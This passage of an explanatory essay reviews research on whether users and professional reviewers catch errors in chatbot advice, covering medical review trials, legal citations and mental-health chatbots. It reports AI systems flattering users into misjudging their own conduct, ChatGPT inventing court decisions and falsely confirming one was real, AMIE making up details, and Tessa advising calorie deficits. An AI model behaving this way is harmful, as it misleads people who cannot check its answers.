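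In the study, patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with doctors' ratings of the same conversations, which suggests that a patient's satisfaction was not a reliable sign of a good answer. This evidence is weak, however, because the doctors rated nearly everything highly, leaving little variation with which patients' ratings could correlate. The researchers also tested only for a correlation above 0.3, so they could have missed a weaker one.

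Preparing for a doctor's appointment is also an easy case, because the doctor can tell the patient if the agent suggests a silly question.

### What readers take for knowledge

People who cannot check an answer have to go by how it sounds. One Oxford participant followed a chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is sensible to judge an answer this way.

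A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these give some indication of how likely it is to be right. Users normally see only the text. The researchers showed people questions with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They compared people's estimates with the model's probabilities in two ways.

The first measure is calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. Sort the answers into groups by confidence. If group m contains nₘ of the N answers, then

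calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

A reader who is 90% sure of each of ten answers, six of which are right, has a calibration error of 0.3. When people judged answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, their calibration errors were much larger than the models' own, mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers call the difference between people's errors and the models' the calibration gap.

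A person can be well calibrated and still be unable to spot errors. If 60% of a chatbot's answers are correct, someone who is 60% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones to reject. The second measure, discrimination, is how often a person is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored between 59% and 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. The models' developers therefore had access to information about which answers were more likely to be wrong that readers didn't get from the text.

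Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who judges a chatbot by how thorough it seems.

In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases, so overruling it slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and they used models that are now old. A current chatbot would get far more of the questions right, but that alone would not help a reader recognise its mistakes.

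*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also found signs that laypeople struggle to judge chatbots' answers to patients' questions. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between several chatbots, but ten laypeople rated them all similarly favourably. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, these results are only suggestive.

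Flattery is a different problem because it affects how people judge themselves as well as the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's reactions to flattering and less flattering AI responses in hypothetical personal conflicts. Flattery raised people's belief that they were in the right by about 2.1 points, from roughly 3.5 on the study's scale. It lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.3 points, from roughly 5.1.

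People in the experiment also rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again, even though these responses misled them about their own conduct. They were stating intentions about imagined conflicts, so the effect on real quarrels may differ. But a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval may be teaching it to mislead them in this way, and a user who judges an answer by whether it felt helpful will not notice.

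### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the chatbot may be wrong. Chatbots already give similar warnings, but some do so much more often than others. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, found that the share of responses that recommended consulting a professional ranged from 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7% for Grok 4.3. The share that said the AI was not a doctor ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 47.4% for Grok 4.3.

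Advice to see a professional may be good, but if an AI gives it with nearly every answer, it hardly helps people tell which answers are wrong.

More detailed warnings can change people's attitudes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of chatbots. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Some participants saw risks specific to health, and some also saw cards explaining how language models work. Everyone then saw the same five conversations with ChatGPT.

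The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a small to medium effect. Cards about health-specific risks lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect.

But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence among people who saw the cards was 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 among those who saw only the disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether either group could tell a good answer from a bad one.

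Lowering people's trust in AI may not help on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and that a warning makes people reject an extra 10% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, they would avoid five errors and reject 95 correct answers. This could still be worthwhile if the errors were dangerous and the people who rejected an answer asked a pharmacist instead, but not if they guessed.

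### Stated doubt, sources and a pause for thought

A warning is more useful when it appears on some answers and not others. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that opened by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They then looked only at cases where the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In these cases, people's confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The analysis selected cases from existing data and didn't test a chatbot that adjusts its wording, but it suggests that readers can use accurate statements of doubt.

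Even so, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They learned which of the AI's answers to distrust, but they didn't know enough to work out the right ones. Someone at home, unlike the participants, can ask another person, so an AI's statement that it is unsure is most useful to people who have somebody to ask.

Links to sources should help people check an AI's answers, and supporters of restriction have asked for them. The best figures on their effect come from a study of physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. When they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they accepted 77% of its correct advice that differed from their own view, compared with 34% when they saw no such support. But they resisted only 35% of its wrong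 advice when they saw support, compared with 92% when they saw none.

The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Still, participants accepted both right and wrong advice more often when a source seemed to support it. Patients who can't evaluate a medical source as well as a doctor probably won't get more protection from it than a doctor does.

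Another remedy, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them to decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. In their review of earlier experiments, Zhou and colleagues list it with other measures that can reduce over-reliance on AI, such as tutorials on machine learning, highlighting uncertain passages and withholding direct answers. The effects vary with the task and the user.

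Deciding first makes sense for someone who has some basis for doing so. A man who thinks his landlord owes him a deposit might notice that the chatbot has misread his lease. The woman with weak kidneys could only guess a dose, and she would learn little about either her guess or the chatbot's answer by comparing them. A better prompt for her would ask what she hasn't mentioned yet, because such omissions did so much damage in the Oxford trial.

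AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what these systems are and how they fail, seems to help with some of this. Zhou and colleagues measured it with two questions, one about what a language model is and one about how to treat the information it gives. Among people who had seen only the disclaimer, those with a poorer understanding of language models trusted them more and were more confident that they knew when to rely on them.

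The risk cards reduced trust more among people with less AI literacy, while people with more AI literacy became more confident in their decisions about when to use a chatbot. Nobody checked whether those decisions were good, so the added confidence may or may not be justified. Zhou and colleagues note that poor self-assessment can undermine people's reliance on AI even when they receive extra guidance. A course on language models also doesn't teach the subject knowledge needed to judge some answers, such as how kidneys remove a drug.

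### Is "informed user" a group of people?

A company that wanted to admit only informed users could not rely on people's confidence, because those who understand the technology least are the most confident. A short quiz about AI would be more objective and might identify people who trust chatbots too much, but nobody has shown that a good score predicts how many medical or legal errors a person will catch.

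Professional knowledge is a better sign that a person can judge what an AI tells them, at least within their profession. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* suggests that physicians notice differences in quality that laypeople miss. But even physicians accepted most of a model's wrong advice when a source appeared to support it.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that most people are poor judges of answers to serious questions, but it casts doubt on the idea that a company could admit only the good judges. Even on one subject, the same person may catch an error in the morning and miss it when she is tired or in pain.

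It is easier to identify uses of AI where people can check the answer than to identify people who are able to judge it. A patient preparing for an appointment can soon ask the doctor about what the AI said. A programmer can run the code, and someone who has asked for a plain version of a leaflet can compare it with the original. These people can test the answer against something outside the conversation, so they don't have to judge it by how it sounds. A company can often tell from the question whether such a test is possible. It can't tell whether the person has the original leaflet to hand, but its chatbot could ask.

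## Does professional review catch the errors?

Supporters of graduated review want a professional to judge the answers that patients can't. But a professional can also spoil answers that were right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, and that a reviewer catches 40% of those errors but wrongly changes 4% of the correct answers. By the earlier formula, the final error rate is

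0.05 × (1 − 0.4) + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.03 + 0.038 = 0.068

or 6.8%. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 start out wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of them and spoils 38 that were right, which leaves 68 wrong answers. Patients would have done better without her.

The reviewer leaves 96% of the correct answers alone and spoils the other 4%. Because there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one, she would have to catch more than 76% of the errors to do more good than harm.

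A more accurate chatbot makes her job harder. Nobody can catch more than 100% of the errors, so a reviewer can lower the error rate only if

e > f / (1 + f)

A reviewer who catches every error but wrongly rejects 4% of correct answers will add more errors than she removes if the chatbot is wrong less than about 3.8% of the time.

The formula counts every false rejection as a full error, although many do less harm. In the example, her review still reduces total harm if false rejections do, on average, less than about 53% as much harm as the errors she catches would have done.

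### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

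On average, people and AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or images, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A pharmacist who approves or rejects a dose is choosing between fixed options, so the result for those tasks applies to her.

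Performance depended even more on whether people or the AI were better at the task on their own. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. In spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and with the AI they were right 69% of the time, less often than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

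Professional review may help only for a limited time. A pharmacist who is more accurate about doses than the chatbot will improve its answers, but once the chatbot is more accurate than she is, she may start to make them worse. If the chatbot becomes more accurate for ordinary patients while she remains more accurate for unusual ones, she should review only the answers about unusual patients.

In the meta-analysis, people did not perform significantly better or worse when the AI explained its suggestion or stated how confident it was, although both are popular remedies.

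The result weakens the case for human involvement less than it seems to, because people with AI did considerably better than people without it (g = 0.64). A hospital that relies on doctors alone can take this as a reason to give them AI, but it isn't a reason for a company that already has an accurate chatbot to put a doctor between the chatbot and the patient.

The results also varied widely around the average. Nearly all of that variation (97.7%) reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average can't predict how well a particular clinic's reviewers will do. The experiments also took place before most of today's chatbots existed, and the tasks researchers choose to study may not resemble a pharmacist's work. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, as when software reads a scan and a doctor talks to the patient.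 In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone said that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson.

### Reviewers who never learn the outcome

The people in these experiments had little chance to get better at judging the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, a participant had one session with no practice and made 30 judgements without learning which were right. Only ten of the papers included any condition in which people received the correct answer afterwards.

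When people got this feedback, the combination of human and AI tended to outperform whichever was better alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback it tended to do worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its suggestions, with a gain when people got feedback (g = 0.30, again not clearly different from zero) and a clear loss when they didn't (g = −0.31). Explanations may simply persuade people until they have seen the AI give good reasons for a wrong answer.

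The studies in this comparison differed in many other ways. None randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that test feedback directly.

Their finding still matters for graduated review, because most reviewers would work without feedback. A pharmacist who approves a chatbot's dose for a stranger won't usually hear what happened to him. If the dose was too high, she may repeat the mistake for years. A clinic would have to arrange feedback for her, such as by telling her about later hospital admissions or having a second pharmacist check some of her decisions.

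### A doctor approves the AI's plan

Early medical trials with GPT-4, now an old model, suggested that expertise might not be enough to judge AI output well. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 didn't realise how good it was and made little use of it. But they were using it for help with the cases, so the trial didn't test whether doctors would catch errors in an AI's answer before a patient saw it.

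Google researchers have since tested a system much closer to graduated review. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, to question patients without advising them. A separate program screens each reply and rewrites it if it contains a diagnosis or a recommendation meant for that patient. When AMIE has enough information, it ends the conversation, writes a medical note with its diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads and edits the note and message, then either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

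With such a system, the woman with weak kidneys could describe her tablets at midnight and get a doctor-approved dose the next morning. The system would also prompt her for information about her kidneys, which she might not have thought to mention.

In the test, actors played patients by text in 60 scripted cases. Each case went to AMIE, to one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and to one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow AMIE's rule against giving advice and write the same kinds of documents. Another 20 doctors, with more experience, then reviewed the documents without knowing who had written them, and 19 independent doctors rated the results.

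| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

AMIE did well in most respects. It asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that the scriptwriters considered important, compared with 40% to 52% for the human groups. The actors preferred talking to it, and the reviewing doctors preferred its cases to those of the early-career doctors.

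Averaged over all cases, the reviewers' edits made no significant difference to the quality of the diagnoses or plans. They improved AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The drafts by human clinicians were weaker, and the same reviewers improved them more often. As in the earlier arithmetic, changes to a draft that is already good are less likely to help and more likely to do harm. Vedadi and colleagues warn that part of the pattern may be statistical, since an unusually good draft has more room to get worse.

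A diagnosis score may not measure what the reviewers did well. Many of their edits added a warning or sent the patient to a higher level of care, and in the examples the researchers read, reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up. Advice about follow-up appointments also improved. Such changes could save a life without altering the diagnosis. But the independent raters thought the reviewers had failed to edit the patient's message properly in 43.3% of AMIE's cases.

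The reviewing doctors accepted 93.3% of AMIE's messages. That figure doesn't show whether they noticed the errors, because doctors who approved every message without reading it would have accepted 100%.

Reviewing took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That would let each doctor serve more patients, but it would still take far too long to review every medical question people ask a chatbot. Several reviewers found the work tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

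The study has serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The patients were played by actors with a script, who are easier to interview than frightened patients. The human clinicians had to collect symptoms by text without discussing them, which few had ever done, so their results are weak evidence of how they would perform in a clinic. The reviewers had no training for the task and complained that the software gave them too few ways to contact the patient. They might have caught more errors with training and better software. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the research.

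### A clinic in Boston

Real patients have since used AMIE. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) invited people with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic to chat with a newer version beforehand, and 100 did so between April and November 2025. This version had no rule against discussing diagnoses, and at the end of the chat it told patients what might be wrong with them.

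Two layers of review protected the patients. A doctor watched each conversation live over a video call and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the advice looked dangerous. Up to five days later, the patient saw another doctor or a nurse practitioner, who was supposed to have read the transcript.

The doctors supervising AMIE never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up about three. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 88 of the 98 cases the researchers analysed, and put it first in 55. Doctors who compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians', without being told which was which, found no significant difference in safety but considered the clinicians'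 plans more practical and more cost-effective.

These results are good for a first trial, but the trial was small. Even if none of 100 conversations is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and patients needed a computer and good English. The trial had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE, and Brodeur and colleagues did not set out to measure how many of AMIE's errors the supervisors missed.

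In the clinic study, clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. The patients still saw a clinician, who could ask them questions from scratch. But if review had meant approving a message, as in the experiment with actors, a reviewer that short of time would have had to delay it or approve it unread. Live supervision avoids this problem but requires a doctor's full attention for every conversation, which no company could provide for a billion people.

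### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, software checks clinicians' decisions for mistakes, rather than the other way around. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the software, called AI Consult, during 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. As the clinical officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o reviews each step in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing wrong and a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which she can ignore. For a serious concern, it shows a red warning that she has to acknowledge before she can go on, though she can still keep her decision.

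Penda randomly gave the software, AI Consult, to about half of its clinicians. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. These figures imply that, without the software, the reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, so it had many errors to catch.

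Patients did not clearly feel the benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the software said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many patients would probably have recovered anyway. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the doctors who rated the records.

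An earlier version of the software gave clinicians feedback only when they asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. The new version interrupted them with red warnings, but clinicians who could see the warnings left a serious concern unresolved in only slightly fewer visits than colleagues for whom the software ran invisibly. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings and found most of them good.

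Some of the reasons were practical. The software was slow, so by the time a warning appeared, a clinician might already have told the patient what would happen next, and it is awkward to take that back. People also learned to ignore warnings when there were too many, so Penda had to tolerate some gaps in the records. The company then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and showed every clinician how often they left a serious concern unresolved. The effect on errors grew after that. Clinicians also began to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them, and the share of visits with an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35%.

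Penda's arrangement has an advantage over asking a doctor to approve an AI's draft, because Penda's clinician has to form her own opinion first. The AI then alerts her mostly when its output differs from hers. A doctor who is asked to approve a draft starts from the AI's draft and has to find a reason to disagree with it.

But at Penda the AI checked the work of clinicians who had examined the patient, so a company can't copy that arrangement by hiring someone to read a chatbot's answers. The study is good evidence for using AI in clinics, but only indirect evidence for having clinicians review what a chatbot tells the public. Korom and colleagues also show that even correct warnings change little until someone makes sure people act on them.

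### Invented cases

Lawyers who use chatbots provide an unplanned test of whether informed users catch errors. They know that chatbots invent court decisions, they are trained to look decisions up, and a judge can punish them if they don't. The errors are also unusually easy to catch, because searching a legal database for an invented case's name or reference number will show that the case doesn't exist.

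The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal judge in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury he said he had suffered on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response, and he cited several fake court decisions that ChatGPT had supplied. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, but LoDuca did not read any of the cases it cited.

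Avianca's lawyers told the judge that they could not find the decisions, and he ordered Mata's side to produce them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. The two lawyers then filed texts of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He said there was nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate.

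Two professionals had approved the document without catching errors that a simple search would have exposed. Schwartz had tested ChatGPT's answer by asking ChatGPT. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he arguably lacked both the means and the habit of checking elsewhere.

The airline's lawyers did catch the errors, and they had good reason to look for them. In court, the opposing side gains by finding mistakes. Medicine mostly lacks this kind of review, so the woman with weak kidneys has no opponent checking her chatbot's answer for errors.

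The case became famous, but others kept making the same mistake. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI. Many involved people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of careless lawyers. The database also can't show how often lawyers catch these errors, because it omits those they caught before filing and those nobody has found. But it does show that a professional licence and the threat of a fine don't guarantee that a lawyer will check AI output.

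### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias can grow as errors become rarer, because the effort of checking is nearly always wasted. If a chatbot is wrong in 5% of its answers, a pharmacist who reviews 100 a day will come across about five errors daily. If it is wrong in 0.1%, she will come across about one every ten working days, and may have stopped expecting any by then.

Time pressure makes this worse. The reviewer can approve an answer with a click, but to reject it she has to look up the drug, write a new answer and perhaps phone the patient. When the queue is long, she can save time by trusting the AI, and nobody will complain unless the answer was wrong.

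Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In a 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found growths that can turn into cancer in about 28% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in about 22% a few months after they began using it. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. Penda's clinicians, by contrast, seem to have learned from their software. This may be because they had to make the first judgement themselves, though their coaches may also have helped.

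Research on AI assistance mostly overlooks how people's behaviour changes as they get used to an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They suggest separately measuring the effect of the AI's advice the first time someone sees it, how that effect changes with experience, and how well the person works once the AI is gone. To do this, researchers would have to give people the AI at different times and later take it away from some of them.

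A short trial could greatly overstate the benefit of professional review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and a pharmacist wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers. In her first week she catches 60% of the errors, so about 30 of every 1,000 answers are wrong after her review, down from 50. A year later she catches 30%, and about 45 are wrong. A one-week trial would show nearly four times the benefit that patients get a year later.

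People can also trust an AI too little. Those who have seen it fail may distrust it when it is right, and those who see too many warnings may dismiss them all, as Penda found. Wang and Baiocchi also allow that people may gradually learn when to trust the AI. A longer trial could therefore make review look either better or worse, which may depend partly on the feedback people get about outcomes.

### Who takes the blame

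Ben Green doubts that people can perform the oversight that rules such as the EU's Article 14 assign to them, and he thinks weak review can do more harm than none. In his 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies, which typically rely on an official to recognise a bad recommendation and overrule it.

On his account, the rules therefore protect the wrong party. An agency can justify using an unreliable algorithm, which it could not otherwise defend, by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The official then approves most of the algorithm's errors. When one causes a scandal, the agency can blame her for missing it, although others chose the system and set her caseload.

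The official is in a position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 paper, called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot switched itself off and the pilots mishandled the plane. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

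Anthropic's rule for high-risk advice holds the business that uses Claude responsible for the accuracy of the advice, but it doesn't limit how many answers a reviewer must check in a day. A clinic could give a pharmacist 72 seconds to check each dose Claude suggests. If she missed an error, the clinic would be responsible under the rule but could still blame her for approving the dose.

Defenders of review can accept most of this, because the people Green and Elish describe have too little time, information or power, and an organisation can give them more of each. Results also vary with the design. People greatly improved an AI's bird identifications but worsened its judgements of hotel reviews, and Penda's warnings worked better once managers acted on the data. Rather than conclude that algorithms should run without people, Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that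 the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case.

Under this answer, whoever promises the review has to show that it works. A company that employs a pharmacist to review answers would need to know how many errors she catches and how many correct answers she wrongly changes under her normal workload, not just how many answers she approves.

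Replacing the reviewer with a filter wouldn't fully solve the problem. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that for some rules, including an idealised rule against false statements, no program can block every forbidden output and let every permitted one through. The proof assumes a model that can produce any text, and it doesn't establish how often a good filter would fail in practice. Amer and colleagues call for identifiable people and institutions with the information, time and authority to challenge an outcome or suspend the system. They don't think a person clicking "approve" is enough.

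Without a professional reviewer, the patient would become the moral crumple zone. When she asks a chatbot about her tablets at home, the company has already warned her that the answer may be wrong. If she takes the wrong dose, people can blame her for trusting the answer, even though she was less likely than a pharmacist to notice the error.

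## Is unsupervised AI worse than what people would otherwise have?

A patient who can ask a pharmacist about a dose has good reason to do so rather than rely on a chatbot. If she can't, she will search the web, read the packet leaflet, ring a helpline, ask her sister or guess, and the chatbot only has to be better than those alternatives.

Unsupervised AI is sometimes worse than the sources people would otherwise use. In the Oxford trial, people who used their normal sources named a relevant condition more often than people who used chatbots. In 2024 The Markup, a news site, tested New York City's official chatbot for business owners, which answered that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. City law forbids this in nearly all cases, as a landlord would have learned from the city's own guidance.

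Supporters of restriction tend to compare chatbots with professionals, while supporters of wide access tend to compare them with having no help. Each comparison is right for some users, so much of the dispute depends on how many people would otherwise see a professional, how many would go without help, and how each group fares.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs similar groups of people with and without the AI. Limbic, which makes AI therapy software, announced in *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* that 51.7% of the users with the most exposure to its system recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. But people who feel better may be more likely to keep using an app, so the software may not have caused the difference. Randomly assigning people to use the AI or go without it avoids this problem.

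Unsupervised AI should also be compared with what people would realistically use instead. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that it would close its helpline but keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had tested an earlier Tessa, which used prewritten answers, and found that it helped women at risk of eating disorders more than a waiting list did. The company running it later added generative AI. Users then reported that Tessa was recommending calorie deficits, which is dangerous advice for someone with anorexia, and the charity took it offline. The trial had not tested this version, or compared Tessa with talking to a person, which many callers would otherwise have done.

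Finally, researchers have to count harms and benefits on both sides. Let sᵢ be the share of users whose alternative would be i, such as a search engine, a helpline or nothing. Let B be the average benefit and H the average harm. The net gain from offering the AI is

Σ sᵢ × [(B_AI − Bᵢ) − (H_AI − Hᵢ)]

A trial that compares AI with a waiting list estimates how much better or worse off AI leaves people who would otherwise have waited, but not people who would have seen a therapist. A small trial may also miss rare harms, even if it estimates the benefits well.

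### The shortage of therapists

Mental health is a good test because many people go without help. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in rich countries. Among people with depression, only 23% in rich countries and 8% in poorer ones get treatment that meets minimum standards. Average waits exceed three months.

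Having more therapists would not get everyone into treatment. Some people with mental illness see little need for treatment, prefer to handle their problems alone or feel too busy, according to research that Kuta and colleagues cite. For them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be nothing, even when a therapist is available.

### Therabot

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can help is a 2025 trial of Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers had been developing since 2019. They trained it on conversations written to reflect good therapeutic practice.

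The researchers recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Users spent about six hours with it on average.

According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. These figures compare users with themselves eight weeks earlier, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The control group, which was on a waiting list, also improved. Among people with depression, scores fell by 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points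 in the control group, so roughly half of the improvement may not have been due to the chatbot. The remaining difference is large for a treatment of this kind.

The trial tested AI only under supervision. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from the Dartmouth research centre C4TBH, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice.

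Therabot's 106 users needed 28 interventions, or about one for every four users. At the same rate, a service with a million such users would need about 264,000 interventions over a similar period, as well as staff to read the conversations. Most users of a general chatbot are less ill than Therabot's users were, so they would presumably need fewer interventions.

The trial can't show whether staff prevented a death or did little more than reassure people, because nobody used Therabot without staff. Jacobson denied that the results validated the therapy apps already on sale. His co-author Michael Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The researchers still hold that view in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), where they warn that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis when no clinician oversees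 them.

### Trials against stronger alternatives

*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms*, a trial published in 2026, used a harder comparison. Anat Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list. Anxiety fell from 7.27 to 6.28 points on a 21-point scale among Kai's users and rose in both other groups, according to Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*. Kai's advantage over group therapy was 2.17 points and lasted at least three months.

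PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* points out that the face-to-face therapy Kai beat was delivered in groups of about 20 and did no more for anxiety than the waiting list. Kai also seemed to help with depression, but that difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to HCPLive.

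Kai had some human supervision. Software checked for signs of a crisis, sent the student suitable resources and could bring in professionals in an emergency. The researchers also excluded students who were suicidal or psychotic, so the trial offers no evidence about them.

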